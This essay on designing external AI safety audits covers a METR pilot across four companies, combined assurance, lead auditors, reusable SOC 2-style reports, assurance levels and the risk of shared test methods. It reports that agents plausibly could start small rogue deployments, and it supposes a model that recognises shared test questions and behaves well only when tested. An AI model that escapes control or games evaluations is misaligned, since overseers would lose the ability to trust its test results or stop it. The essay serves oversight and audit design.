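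Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR sorted the evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means covered the harmful actions agents could take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether safeguards would stop them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

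The companies couldn't veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make those deployments highly robust against the companies' attempts to stop them.

The common design let METR examine four companies over the same month and describe an industry-wide risk that none of them could have assessed alone. Because the exercise covered companies rather than a particular model, it didn't have to fit into any company's launch schedule. METR could also reuse the procedure, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

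But the report doesn't show which company was safest. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between participants, who could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. This can hide large differences between companies. Suppose three companies' monitors catch 90% of test attacks and the fourth's catch 30%. An industry report could accurately give the average as 75%, and only the fourth company would learn, from its private report, that it needed to act quickly.

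Any participant could also leave the pilot without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and says future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

These terms made sense for a first attempt, since a company that feared a public ranking might have refused to join. A second round could name every company that starts and publish the same few measurements for each, such as the share of agent activity its monitors cover.

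### Joint plans, lead auditors and reusable reports

One way companies outside AI organise multiple assessors is combined assurance, a term popularised by South Africa's King III governance code in 2009. Managers, internal auditors and outside assessors plan their checks together and report to the board using one list of risks and one rating scale. An AI developer could do this by adding a column to its coverage map for each outside body. One person would collect all requests for evidence and check for duplicates before passing them to the engineers. If two assessors rate a safeguard differently, the board should see both ratings, because an average would hide the disagreement.

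Combined assurance helps a board see all the assessments together, but unlike a group audit, it doesn't make any assessor responsible for an overall conclusion. A company with subsidiaries in ten countries may have several audit firms, and under the international standard ISA 600 one of them acts as group auditor. It decides what the others need to do, supervises and reviews their work, and takes sole responsibility for the opinion on the whole group. American rules also let a lead firm divide responsibility with another firm and disclose this in its report.

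One organisation could test biology, another cybersecurity and a third scheming, while a lead auditor combined their results. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. The Illinois law seems to allow this, because auditors can show competence through experience of contracting with AI safety experts, and a lead auditor must sign the report. The report should name the specialists so that readers can check their independence and track records.

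Group auditors also set a lower error threshold for each subsidiary than for the whole group, because small errors can add up. The lead auditor of an AI system has a similar problem. If five specialists each have a 4% chance of missing a serious problem in their area, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses something is 18%. To keep the overall chance below 5%, the lead auditor has to keep each specialist's chance of a miss to about 1%.

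The third approach is to reuse one report for many readers. Cloud companies do this with SOC 2, a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An auditor examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over matters such as availability and privacy. The company then gives the report to its customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement, so that hundreds of them don't each send an auditor.

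A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six or 12 months. The same distinction would be useful in AI, where a red-teaming exercise on one checkpoint provides little evidence of whether staff answered alerts all year. A Type 2 report also lists the auditor's tests, any failures, and the controls that customers must operate themselves. A similar AI report might include a warning that the results don't apply if customers switch off a filter or give an agent access to their payment systems.

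People who reuse a report can easily forget its limits. A bank might file a SOC 2 report without noticing that it excludes the service the bank uses. AI reports can also go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. In the monitoring example, the finding could lapse when the developer changes the monitor or gives its agents new permissions. The Illinois auditor would then have to ask for a new test instead of copying the old number.

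### Saying how much an audit establishes

Two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. One auditor may have read the company's documents, while another also searched its systems and questioned its staff. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference clear.

At the first level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. Current practice reaches this level at most, and the proposal recommends it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. The near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole organisation.

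Auditors at the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would assume even less and examine all relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, and the proposal calls for research and early pilots to make them feasible.

The levels measure how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions, so a company could get a very poor result at AAL-2. Customers may still treat the number as a safety grade. To prevent this, the report should put the conclusion beside the level, as in "AAL-2: the monitor doesn't meet the company's own target". Giving a level for each major claim would also help, because an auditor may have tested the monitoring thoroughly but taken the company's word about its training data.

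The levels could also improve the required audits. Illinois auditors will report whether a developer has "substantially complied", but neither the law nor the Accord uses a scale for the strength of the evidence. Two auditors could therefore use the same words after very different amounts of checking. Levels alone won't make lenient auditors stricter, so Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body, modelled on the regulator of American auditors, that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

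### The case against sharing too much

If several bodies rely on one assessor, they all inherit that assessor's mistakes. Suppose each of three assessors has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 2.7%. But if they all use the same tests, and those tests can't detect 20% of serious flaws, the chance that all three miss a flaw rises to about 20%, even though each assessor still misses 30% overall. Adding two assessors who use the same tests therefore helps much less than adding two who use different ones.

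If Anthropic, Meta and Google had each used a different supplier, the misconfiguration in Irregular's test environments would probably have affected fewer of them.

Sharing a set of test questions also makes it more likely to end up in a model's training data, because more people handle it. A model that learned to recognise the shared questions could behave well for the specialist evaluator, the government institute and the compliance auditor, so their agreement would be weak evidence of how it behaves outside the tests.

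Common standards can have the same gaps, particularly if developers help write them. The companies that signed the Accord will develop best practices together, and California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge is valuable, but if the companies all find a test expensive, they have little reason to put it in the standard.

These risks are a reason to share evidence more freely than methods. Several assessors can fairly safely use the same logs, documents and interview notes if someone has checked that the logs are complete. In each serious risk area, at least one assessor should choose its own tests and reach a conclusion before reading anyone else's. In the calculation with five developers and 20 releases, a second two-person team for one risk area, working ten days per release, would add 400 person-days a year, or about two full-time people.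 Having three bodies repeat everything would add 29 full-time people.
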